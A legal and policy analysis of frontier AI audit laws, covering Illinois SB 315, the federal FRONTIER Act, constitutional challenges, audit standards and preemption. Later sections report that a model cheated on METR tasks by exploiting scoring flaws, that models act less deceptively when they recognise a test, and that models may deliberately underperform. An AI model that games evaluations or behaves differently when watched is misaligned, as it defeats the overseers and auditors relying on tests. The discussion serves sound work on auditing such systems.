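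No audit under the Act has yet taken place, so "best practices" in auditing frontier AI may be even harder to identify. But courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance against a facial challenge because a business can study a law, ask officials what it means, and plan accordingly.

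Most of Illinois's requirements for developers are also clear. A developer knows whether it hired an auditor and whether it published the report on time. It wrote its own framework, so it can hardly claim to have misunderstood a promise to run a novice trial before each release. The vague words mainly concern how the auditor must work and what it must report, and the Act does not penalize the auditor. To punish a developer over the quality of an audit, the attorney general would have to argue that the work was so poor that no real audit took place.

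The attorney general could win if the auditor had only spent an afternoon reading press releases. Because the wording clearly covers some cases like this one, a court is unlikely to strike down the whole audit clause for vagueness. A harder case would arise if a developer hired a competent firm in 2028 and the attorney general claimed in 2029 that best practice had required the firm to question the live model. The developer should win that case. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the commission had tightened its policy on swearing and nudity only after their programs aired. The state could prevent most such disputes by publishing a standard before the audit year begins.

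### When a federal agency runs the scheme

Giving an agency the final say solves the delegation problem, but developers can then use four arguments to challenge what the agency may do. Recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened most of these arguments.

Since the Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear federal statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation. If the Under Secretary said that a cyberattack tool counted as a "cyber weapon" under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask a judge to disagree. The agency would keep more freedom where Congress clearly left a choice to it, as the bill does when it tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Even then, a judge would check that the requirements stayed within the statute's limits.

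The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop regulators from pushing power companies away from coal under a vague provision of an old statute. The doctrine poses little danger to the FRONTIER Act, which expressly authorizes the licensing of IVOs and the suspension of models. The danger would be much greater if Congress did nothing and the FTC tried to impose annual safety audits on the whole industry under its general power to prevent unfair business practices.

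An agency must also explain its decisions. Courts set aside federal agency action as arbitrary and capricious if officials ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason for what they did. This rule may also bind private regulators. FBT Gibbons reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied it to the Horseracing Authority's formula for charging racetracks and ruled the formula unlawful. Churchill Downs, the track that sued, had received a bill for about $2 million.

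The same standard would apply to a final order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act. If the Secretary stopped a release by copying an IVO's conclusion, without answering the developer's evidence that the novice trial was badly designed, a court could cancel the order. The developer would have little recourse in court for the first weeks, because the bill allows no judicial review of a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the scheme itself is unconstitutional. A duty to give reasons can also protect an audit regime, because a new administration could not repeal the minimum requirements without explaining why.

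The fourth argument concerns juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), after a hearing before its own judge, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish him. Racehorse trainers now make similar claims. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) describes one who says that he was denied a jury and that a private regulator exceeded its authority by punishing him.

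The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because federal or state attorneys general must sue in court to obtain civil penalties. A developer that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. It could ask for a jury to decide whether it had disobeyed, but in that case it could no longer argue that a final order was unjustified.

### A supervisor the President can dismiss

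Congress might want to protect the agency that supervises auditors from political pressure. For about 90 years, it could do so by creating a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The 6-to-3 decision overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it (DLA Piper, 2026).

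The ruling likely covers other commissions that sue in federal court, write binding rules and decide cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. An independent federal commission for AI audits would have at least some of those powers. The Federal Reserve kept its independence, but a new AI regulator would struggle to justify the same exception.

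*Slaughter* does not make the FRONTIER Act unconstitutional. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no protection against dismissal. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). That case involved a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover for free. The Court held that the panel's appointments were valid because the health secretary could dismiss its members and block their recommendations.

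The same control could make the audits less useful. To help a favored developer, a President could have the Under Secretary weaken the minimum requirements or refuse a license to a demanding IVO. The President could also push for an emergency order against a disfavored developer's model. Congress cannot solve this by giving the IVOs the final decision, because the delegation cases require that a public official be able to overrule them.

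Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in could receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers for civil penalties, even if the Justice Department did nothing. But if the Justice Department then sued over the same violations, the state would have to pause its case while the federal one went on. An administration could therefore file a weak suit to delay a state's strong one.

### Which arguments reach Illinois

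Most of these limits apply only to the federal government. Illinois's legislature imposed the audit duty itself, and the state's attorney general has to prove a violation in court.

| Argument | Does it apply to the Illinois audit? | The position under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Private delegation | Only through the Fourteenth Amendment | The Illinois Constitution adds its own limits |
| Vagueness | Yes | Illinois courts can clarify unclear words when they decide cases |
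| *Loper Bright* | No, it interprets a federal statute | Illinois courts still give weight to a state agency's reading of an unclear law |
| Major questions | No, it concerns powers claimed by federal agencies | The legislature clearly required the audit |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Not under federal administrative law | State courts can review an agency's penalties, but not in the same way the attorney general's decision to sue |
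| Jury trial under *Jarkesy* | Not in state court | The state constitution protects jury trials, though generally not for new kinds of statutory claims |
| Presidential removal | No | Voters elect the attorney general |

The difference matters most for the one penalty that Illinois officials can impose themselves, the emergency management agency's daily fine for a missing or false disclosure statement. A federal agency that imposed such a fine after its own hearing might face a challenge under *Jarkesy*. That case rests on the Seventh Amendment, which the Supreme Court has never applied to proceedings in state courts and agencies, so a developer would have to look for a jury right in Illinois law.

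## What an audit measures and against which standard

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet written any for frontier AI. How serious this gap is depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor can answer some questions about a developer's safety testing by checking dates and the developer's framework, but experts would disagree about others even if they had every file.

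### Four objects of an audit

An auditor can check whether the required documents exist, whether the developer followed its own framework, whether its safety tests were sound, and whether the model is safe enough. Suppose a developer has promised a novice trial before every major release and announces that its new model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon.

| Object of the audit | Question about the novice trial | What the auditor needs | Does SB 315 reach it? |
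|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Did the developer publish a framework and a report on the new model? | The developer's website | Yes |
| Compliance with the framework | Did the trial take place before the release, as promised? | The protocol, dates, model version and release records | Yes |
| Soundness of the tests | Could the trial have detected the kind of help it was looking for? | Raw results, the model, and experts in biology and experimental design | In part |
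| Safety of the model | Is the remaining risk low enough to release the model? | All of the above and a rule on acceptable risk | No |

Some of the Act's provisions lead the auditor toward judging the quality of a test, though none directly requires it. The enrolled text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework. If the developer promises to follow a particular testing standard, the auditor can check the novice trial against it, but the auditor has little to check if the developer promises only to take standards into account.

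The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tested eight novices for one afternoon and then announced that its model gives no help. It may have complied fully with its framework and still have misled the public. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To decide whether this statement was reasonable, the auditor has to assess whether the test was sound by asking what a competent scientist could conclude from it.

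Published descriptions of the audit differ on what it checks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a check on the model itself. The Act's wording is closer to the narrower compliance check that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes, although the ban on misleading statements makes the audit somewhat broader. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe under either reading.

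### Why financial auditing is a poor model

Supporters of these laws often compare AI auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* says the auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". The comparison works for matters such as access to confidential files, but it works badly for audit findings, because accounting has settled rules for what makes a figure correct and AI safety testing does not.

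Suppose a website sells a concert ticket for $100, keeps $10 and passes $90 on to the promoter. Its revenue from the sale could be $100 or $10. Under American accounting rules, the answer depends on whether the website controlled the ticket before the customer got it. If the website only arranged the sale, it must report $10. An auditor who finds $100 in the books can call the figure wrong, cite the rule, and expect other auditors to agree. Accountants still have to use judgment, for example when they estimate how many of a bank's loans will go bad. But they have rules for making the estimate, and they can later compare it with the number of loans that went bad.

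No comparable rule covers a novice trial. Two competent teams could test the same model, one with 20 novices over two days and the other with 100 over a month, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Later events rarely show which team was right. If a year passes without a biological attack, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

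A developer also has many models and changes them often. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the developer. An auditor might test the public product and never see an internal research model with broader permissions. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. It might guard its public product well but leave the model weights easy to steal. A balance sheet stays correct because it describes a company on a fixed date, but Brundage and colleagues want each AI audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true.

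### ISO standards and the federal testing center

One candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that any organization can use, from a hospital with a scheduling tool to a frontier developer. It requires the organization to adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess its risks, choose controls, and correct problems it finds. An outside certifier can then check its work. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI.

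Keith reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has suggested that lawmakers draw on established bodies such as ISO for objective ways to document compliance. Keith's report does not mention a particular standard. Some developers already use ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to the standard.

The standard would help an Illinois auditor most with internal controls, which he has to assess in detail. He could use it to judge whether someone with real authority was in charge of the novice trial and whether the company corrected earlier mistakes. He could not use it to judge whether 20 novices were enough, because each organization sets its own risk criteria. A developer could run a weak biological test in an orderly way and still keep its certificate.

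The US government's testing center works more directly on whether tests are sound. The government recently renamed the center, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Early in 2026, the center asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can score. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A second publication, described in NIST's *New Report*, covers the statistics of benchmark results.

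NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations and took comments on it until October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A developer could adapt such a method to its own risks, but different developers' results would then be harder to compare. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that another NIST program tests models on previously unseen data. This guards against high scores from models that were trained on the answers.

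The center has also joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before the agents resume work. An Illinois auditor could compare these practices with the incident procedures that a developer must describe in its framework.

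Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It has a budget of only $10 million a year, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to listen to it.

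The center's guides would bind a developer in Illinois only if the developer promised to follow them or the state adopted them. Even then, they would cover only part of the problem, because a guide to automated benchmarks is of little use for a trial on human volunteers.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on what the auditor examined and what he took on trust.

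At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They question several versions of the model through an ordinary software connection, read its written reasoning, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also see a few internal documents and interview key staff, but they take most of what the company tells them at face value. They would probably notice if the model gave dangerous instructions under standard tests, or if the company's records plainly contradicted its policy. They would miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and anything the company chose to hide. The paper very loosely estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, and it acknowledges that this work would not be called an audit in some other fields.

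AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor gets samples of the test logs and training data, records of how the company used its computers, and the documents behind its release decisions. He can remove all the safeguards and interview people in several departments. He repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model he examined is the one customers use. In the novice trial, he might discover that the company ran three trials and reported only the most reassuring one. He still assumes that his samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving him. The audit costs an estimated $1 million or more.

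AAL-3, or high assurance, requires auditors to audit a company over several years. They can examine all the models and training data, read internal messages about safety, and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They use automated monitoring to detect large training runs that the company has not disclosed. They have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The paper also says that someone other than the company should pay them.

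AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for a company that may be cheating with great skill and ample resources. Several separate teams make surprise inspections, check logs that reveal tampering, and take apart samples of the computer chips. The paper borrows the idea from arms control and suggests it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China. The audit still depends on nobody having found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption. An audit at either of the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 the paper considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

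They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Illinois audit does not fit neatly on the scale, because the auditor may see more documents than AAL-1 provides but may have no right to query the model, a right that even AAL-1 includes. The Act does not stop him from stating an assurance level in his report.

The levels cannot replace a safety standard, because an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had met a worthless one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful safety standards to check companies against.

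### Whether standards must come before audits

The trade groups CCIA and NetChoice wanted Illinois to study third-party audits before requiring them. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, CCIA said the state should first find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep their work consistent, and whether they need a license. Otherwise, it warned, audits might become "process for process's sake". In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on behalf of NetChoice that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties.

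There is good evidence that the science of AI safety testing is immature, including NIST's own admission. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight.

Part of NetChoice's testimony is about rules that an Illinois auditor will never apply. Bos objects to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk," asking whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable, and to a vague definition of risk to children. Neither provision is in the Act's definitions or in the section that the auditor checks. Her more general complaint about unclear standards does apply to the enacted text, but the audit clause is probably not unclear enough to be unconstitutionally vague.

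The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop standards and methods. Brundage and colleagues report that auditors have already run early pilots at AAL-1. The pilots show that auditors can do the work, but not that two firms would reach the same conclusion about the same developer.

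Supporters get their best evidence from the history of accounting. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring companies that sold shares to the public to file accounts certified by independent accountants. The profession's main rule-making committee began issuing accounting rules only in 1939. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission started requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase Illinois now uses. The accountants' professional body did not approve a written set of those standards until 1948.

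However, some early audits were poor. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but had not visited the warehouses to inspect the stock or written to customers to confirm what they owed. Accepted practice required neither step until the profession made both standard in 1939. An AI auditor who reads the test protocols without querying the model could make a similar mistake.

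Accountants also started with centuries of bookkeeping practice, which AI auditors lack. And the fraud cost investors money, while a mistaken report on biological safeguards could contribute to a mass killing. It would be reckless to rely on disasters to improve AI audits.

The trade groups are therefore right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe against an agreed standard, and largely right about the soundness of tests. Their argument is much weaker against an audit that mainly checks whether the developer published its framework and did what it promised, because auditors can already check those things. Delaying audits would also keep auditors from gaining the experience needed to develop good standards.

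Illinois could improve the first audits even while the science of safety testing remains unsettled. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency could ask auditors to compare a sample of raw test results with the published summary, confirm which version of the model the company tested, and state what they accepted without verifying.

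### What an auditor could certify at 40 hours

Even a test that produces a single number can leave an auditor without an answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The result is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

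In June 2026 METR published time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. A model can cheat by, for example, exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Counting every cheating run as a failure would put the model below that threshold, so the developer would not need the safeguards. Leaving those runs out would give a time horizon of 71 hours, and counting them as successes would give a higher one still, so the developer would need the safeguards in both cases.

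Counting a run as a success when the model cheated may exaggerate its ability, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure may hide a real ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had been unable to cheat. It would also reward the developer for not fixing the cheating, since a model that cheats more often would score lower and be less likely to face the safeguards. There is another reason to doubt the highest figure, 270 hours. That is nearly seven weeks of work at 40 hours a week, and when a test has few tasks that long, evaluators have to infer the result from shorter ones.

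An auditor could certify which version of the model METR tested, how many runs involved cheating, and that the calculation gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 71 under another scoring rule. The auditor could not certify that the model was below the 40-hour threshold unless the law or the developer's framework specified the scoring rule in advance. If the framework counted cheating as failure, the auditor would have to find that the model was below the threshold. The auditor could still criticize the test for using a bad rule, but that would not be a finding of non-compliance.

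A legislature that wanted such a threshold could specify how to calculate the figure, as accounting rules do for the concert ticket. It could, for instance, require the extra safeguards if any reasonable scoring method puts the model above 40 hours. It should also require someone to read the records of what the model did. Kapoor makes this point about the flight-booking agent, which may book the right flight after making a serious mistake. The federal center has also taken up the problem in a research post that NIST lists as *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

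### Models that recognize a test

An auditor also has to consider whether the model behaved normally during the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed AI models conversations from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 times in 100, compared with about 92 for people. Later models may well do better.

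There is some evidence that this recognition changes how models behave. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user, when they believed they were being tested. A clean result on a test for deception may therefore mean only that the model recognized the test. Similarly, a model that recognized a novice trial could give the novices less help than it would give a real customer.

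Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and examine the model's internals. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals connected with recognizing a test and found that the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 use access to a model's internals to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming. An Illinois auditor may have no right to that access. If the developer refused it, the auditor would have to report that the company ran its tests as promised but that he could not check whether the model had recognized them.

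## Federal preemption and interstate commerce

Congress could end the Illinois audits through preemption even if auditors did them well. Preemption takes three forms.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Act stopped state attorneys general from applying their own guidelines to fare advertisements.

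Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda for selling her a car without an airbag. Federal safety rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that her suit was preempted because it would have taken that choice away.

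Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, even rules that agree with it. Nuclear safety is one such field. In a 1983 case brought by Pacific Gas & Electric, the Supreme Court said that California could not regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, though it let the state stop new plants for economic reasons.

None of these currently threatens the Illinois audit, because Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws without such a law.

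### What the President and the agencies can do alone

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes, and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can override a state statute only if the Constitution or Congress gave the President that power. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, as an international court had ordered, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum could not displace Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it.

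President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, but it left every state AI law in force. Some headlines said he had blocked those laws, which Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) called a failure of basic civics. A leaked draft had criticized California's frontier AI law, but the final text named only Colorado's, according to DLA Piper (2025).

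The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states. Her memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, made such suits the group's "sole responsibility". It listed two main grounds for suing: a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or existing federal regulations preempt it. The second ground is weak against Illinois because no federal regulation appears to govern safety audits of frontier models. The task force can block a state law only if a court agrees with it.

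A broader task force has since absorbed this group. It still sues states, but it also coordinates cases against foreign agents and criminals who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

The order also used federal funding to pressure states. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and to withhold certain broadband funds from states that have such laws, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. These "non-deployment" funds are the money left over once a state has paid for its new networks. The order also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

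The funding condition pressures states but does not preempt their laws, because a state that loses a grant can still enforce its law. States can also challenge the condition, because Congress controls federal spending. In *City of Chicago v. Sessions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that the attorney general could not withhold police grants from cities that declined to help immigration agents, because Congress had not authorized that condition. Illinois would argue that Congress did not tie broadband money to AI policy either. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an account of the dispute from late November, describes the condition but mentions no state that has lost money under it.

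On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The framework's recommendations have no legal force, and Congress has not enacted them. The leading House bill has since moved toward protecting stronger state laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went a little further, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Sequeira reported that the proposal singled out a ban on algorithmic discrimination that Colorado had already repealed. EPIC replied on July 31 that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

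Even a final policy statement would only give the FTC's interpretation of the law, and it would not bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and let a patient keep the damages she had won. The FTC's theory also applies poorly to Illinois's audit law, because it concerns rules that might change what an AI system tells people, and an audit law does not regulate the system's answers.

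### What "new" means in section 9

An act of Congress could preempt the state laws. The current House proposal began as a June 2026 discussion draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that the tech industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

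Section 9 of the House text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The auditing area includes any duty to let an outsider examine a model, its weights or its test results. A duty to hire an auditor every year is clearly a substantive obligation, but it is harder to determine whether it is "new" because the bill does not define the word.

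If Congress passed this text in July 2027, Illinois would have enacted its audit duty a year earlier, but no developer would have to hire an auditor until January 2028. A judge could therefore read "new" in at least three ways.

| A state obligation is "new" if | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The Illinois audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| The state enacted it after the federal law | Survives | Survives |
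| It first binds developers after the federal law | Survives | Falls |
| It adds to what federal law requires | Falls where it demands more | Falls where it demands more |

The first reading is the most natural. Illinois would argue that it imposed the obligation in July 2026 and only gave developers time to prepare. A developer would answer that no developer has to be audited until 2028, so the obligation is new when it begins.

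The sponsors' stated purpose supports the third reading. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill, SB 53 was already in force, and only the third reading would let the clause reach all of them. But Congress has written that rule more plainly before. Its 1976 law on medical devices bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A judge who focused on the text of section 9 could reasonably hold the sponsors to the weaker word they chose, while one who gave weight to their stated purpose could rule against Illinois. Illinois could not rely on a presumption against preemption to settle the question, because in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) the Supreme Court declined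 to apply one when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

If the Illinois audit duty were preempted, it would end before a federal one took its place. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but developers would have a year after enactment to hire an auditor under the federal bill. In this example, they could go without any required audit until July 2028. Some might never be required to have one. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over the past three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. Section 9 would still protect it from the Illinois duty, because the clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, however small.

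Even under the reading most favorable to Illinois, the legislature could keep the present audit but could not add new obligations, such as a right for auditors to interview staff or question the live model. It therefore could no longer fix the weaknesses that the first audits revealed.

Under the bill, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and set rules for the AI systems they buy. Illinois, for example, might refuse to purchase a model from a developer that has not been audited. California's registration rules for auditors would probably also survive preemption, because they impose duties on auditors rather than developers.

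### A federal floor

The clause described above is close to a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan published an outline that would make it a floor, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one and only weaker laws would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general had urged Congress to prohibit preemption of state AI laws altogether (Crowell & Moring's *State AG News*, 2026).

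If the statute did not name someone to decide whether a state law is more protective, judges would decide, probably after a developer sued or refused to pay a penalty. Federal health privacy rules work roughly this way. They let states keep privacy protections that are "more stringent" than the federal ones, a phrase that the rules define and courts apply one provision at a time.

Congress could instead give the decision to an agency, as it did with car emissions. California may set its own standards only if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The agency withdrew one waiver in 2019, under President Trump, and restored it in 2022, under President Biden. An Under Secretary of Commerce whom the President could dismiss would face the same political pressure. Courts would decide more slowly, but an administration would find them harder to influence.

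How the state and federal audits are compared matters as much as who compares them. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal one would, and it applies to some companies that the federal bill would not cover. But it gives the auditor less access and lets the developer hide more from officials. If a court compared the two audits as a whole, it might find the Illinois one weaker and displace all of it. If it compared them clause by clause, Illinois could keep its wider scope while developers followed the federal rules on access. Congress should specify the clause-by-clause method so that a state doesn't lose a strong provision because of a weak one.

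A federal floor would not give the industry the single rulebook it wants, since any state could still go further. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of CCIA told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". On the same panel, EPIC's Alan Butler answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. His approach would reduce the differences between state laws only if the federal standard were high enough that few states wanted to exceed it.

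### The interstate commerce argument

A developer can challenge a state audit law even if Congress never acts. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce on their own, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. A challenger can argue that a state law discriminates against outsiders, controls conduct in other states, or burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

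The leading case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in those states faced large costs to keep selling in California. The Supreme Court let the law stand.

The pork producers admitted that the law did not discriminate, because it treated Californian farmers the same way. Illinois has a similar defense, even if its audit duty falls entirely on companies based elsewhere. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations in Maryland, although every affected producer came from outside the state. Illinois's law would discriminate only if it favored local businesses, for example by requiring developers to hire an auditor based in Chicago.

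The producers relied mainly on the second argument, that California was in practice regulating farms in Iowa. The Court rejected any general rule against state laws with such effects, because many ordinary laws change what companies do in other states. It read its earlier cases on this point as mostly about states that had tried to get lower prices for their own consumers at other states' expense.

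Illinois's position here is weaker than California's was, because California regulated pork sold in California. The Illinois Act classifies a developer as large based on its computing power and revenue, whether or not it sells anything in the state. The audit also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, perhaps entirely in San Francisco. Illinois can reply that a biological attack might kill people in Illinois wherever the model was running, but that argument connects the law to possible harm in the state rather than to a sale there.

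In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit considered an Indiana law that regulated how makers of e-cigarette liquid ran their factories, including which qualifications their outside security firms needed. The court held that Indiana could not impose these rules on factories in other states, even if their products were sold in Indiana. *Ross* undermines much of that reasoning, but a developer would certainly cite the case, since the Illinois Act also specifies whom a company in another state must hire. The legislature could make the Act easier to defend by limiting the duty to developers that offer a model to people in Illinois. The audit of purely internal models would remain the part most open to challenge.

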